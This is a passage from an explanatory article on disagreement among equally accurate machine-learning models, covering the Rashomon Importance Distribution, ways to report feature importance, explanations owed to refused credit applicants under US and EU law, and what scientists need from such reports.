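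Their solution is to average distributions instead of scores. For every value k, they compute the share of good models in each resample for which a feature's importance is at most k, then average these shares over the resamples. Suppose income has an importance of zero or less in 2 of 10 good models from one resample and in 900 of 1,000 from another. The averaged share is (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 0.55. Pooling all the models would give 0.89, because most of them come from the second resample.

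With B resamples, the estimated share at a given k is within t of its long-run value with probability at least 1 − δ if

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

Keeping the error to at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 738 resamples. This guarantee covers only the error from using a limited number of resamples of the existing data. To draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with losses similar to those of the true process also give features similar importance. This assumption is doubtful for redundant features such as income and the debt ratio, which accurate models can use interchangeably.

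Donnelly and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks. It separated relevant from irrelevant features perfectly, but so did four simpler methods. Its main advantage was in estimating how important each feature was. Intervals computed from one dataset contained the true function's importance in 95% of checks on new datasets, while each competing method missed it almost every time for at least one feature. Intervals from independent datasets also overlapped more. On tasks with noise, their median Jaccard index was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two methods that consider all good models but do not resample the data.

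They then looked for genes that predict high HIV activity in infected cells from two donors. The top gene, LINC00486, had no previous link to HIV in the literature. Its importance was above zero with probability 78.4%. An importance range would have been inconclusive, because it included zero in 96.2% of resamples.

The figures seem to contradict the paper's description of this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. If the range includes zero in nearly every resample, good models that do not need the gene are nearly always available. The 78.4% is better evidence that the gene is often useful, which is still a good reason to study it. The result also may not apply to other people, because there were only two donors.

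The method requires the full Rashomon set for every resample. When the paper appeared, this was possible for decision trees, linear models and generalized linear models such as logistic regression. The simulations alone involved more than 10.8 million models.

### Comparing the reports

A bank could also report a few representative explanations and the share of models each one represents. The table shows each kind of report for the earlier applicant whose attribution for years of employment had opposite signs in different models, and for the earlier bank whose models were split evenly between income and the debt ratio.

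| Report | Years of employment | Income and debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.5 for each |
| Range | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 for each |
| Distribution | 60% at 0.5, 40% at −0.5 | Half at 0 and half at 1, for each |
| Partial order | Leaves the feature out | Leaves both features out |
| Representative explanations | One positive (60%), one negative (40%) | Income only (50%), debt ratio only (50%) |

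Only the representative explanations show that no model uses both income and the debt ratio. Ranges and distributions treat each feature separately, so they would look the same if half the models used both features and half used neither. The partial order leaves out both features because each has a score of 0, which is not positive, in some models, even though every model depends entirely on one or the other.

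Representative explanations may stand for groups that are arbitrary sections of a continuum, as with the cancer models, and the groups' shares depend on which models the bank trained. The Rashomon Importance Distribution has a similar weakness because it counts every good model equally. If a type of model allows many near-copies of one solution, that solution gets more weight.

For a fixed set of trained models, all five reports need the same explanations, so showing disagreement takes little extra computation. Searching the whole Rashomon set takes a lot of computation, but only the strongest claims require it. It is less clear which report people understand best. Laberge and colleagues argue that their diagrams are simple to interpret, but they did not test them on users.

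### What a refused applicant needs

Alice needs to know why the deployed model refused her. If that model is in the Rashomon set, every statement in the partial order is true of it, so a partial order is safer than an average. But a partial order can still omit the main reason for the refusal. If the deployed model relies only on income and other accurate models don't use income, it will be missing from the consensus.

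US law also focuses on the actual decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. A circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, published in the Federal Register (2024), quotes the requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". An average over models the lender did not use would be hard to reconcile with this wording.

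On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew many of its guidance documents, including the circular quoted above and *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which covers credit decisions based on complex algorithms (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*, 2025). The withdrawal did not repeal the statute or the regulation.

*CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a trade article in National Mortgage Professional, states that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, 2026, again requiring lenders that use complex algorithms to give specific and accurate reasons. This claim needs confirmation from the CFPB, particularly because the article's description closely resembles the withdrawn 2022 circular. Lenders' basic duty to give reasons does not depend on the new circular.

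The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The explanation has to cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This also suggests that it should describe the system the lender used, not others it might have trained.

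Those alternatives can still matter to Alice. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) notes that an applicant may have grounds to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan. Alice may also face a different model when she reapplies. Ganesh and colleagues report that advice on how to reverse one model's decision often fails on another, so the advice may be useless after the bank updates its model. A bank could explain the deployed model and separately state how many equally accurate models would also have refused her, and whether the suggested change would work on them.

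Haghighat and colleagues would rather reduce the disagreement before deployment. One of their procedures finds the two models that disagree most on held-out data and checks which is less accurate where they disagree. It then shifts that model's predictions towards the correct labels and the average prediction. After many rounds, a developer can train one interpretable model to imitate the results, so Alice would have a single model to ask about.

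Banks can also use disagreement to decide which cases a person should review, much as selective ensembles abstain when the vote is close. In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) send a case to review if the ensemble's prediction is close to the threshold or its members' predictions change too much under small changes to the input. This let far fewer wrong predictions through than checking a single model did, but sent moderately more cases to review. They warn that models can agree and all be wrong. Like selective ensembles, their test uses only predictions, so it cannot detect when models give conflicting reasons for the same refusal.

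### What a scientist needs

A scientist who wants to know what predicts default in general has no deployed model to explain, so statements that hold across models are more useful. The best format depends on what the scientist will do next. A distribution is probably more useful than a partial order for choosing which genes to study in expensive experiments, because a gene that matters in most good models may be worth testing even if some don't use it. To claim that prediction requires a gene, the scientist needs the range of reliance on it across good models, and the lower end must be clearly above no reliance.

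Models can agree on a feature's importance and still be misleading if the data lacks an important variable. For example, if nobody recorded job loss, every accurate model might rely on late payments partly because they follow job loss. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) extends importance bounds to this situation by allowing for the largest shift in a feature's importance that the unobserved variables could cause. The bounds then apply to importance with the missing variables taken into account, which agreement between models trained on the recorded data cannot establish.
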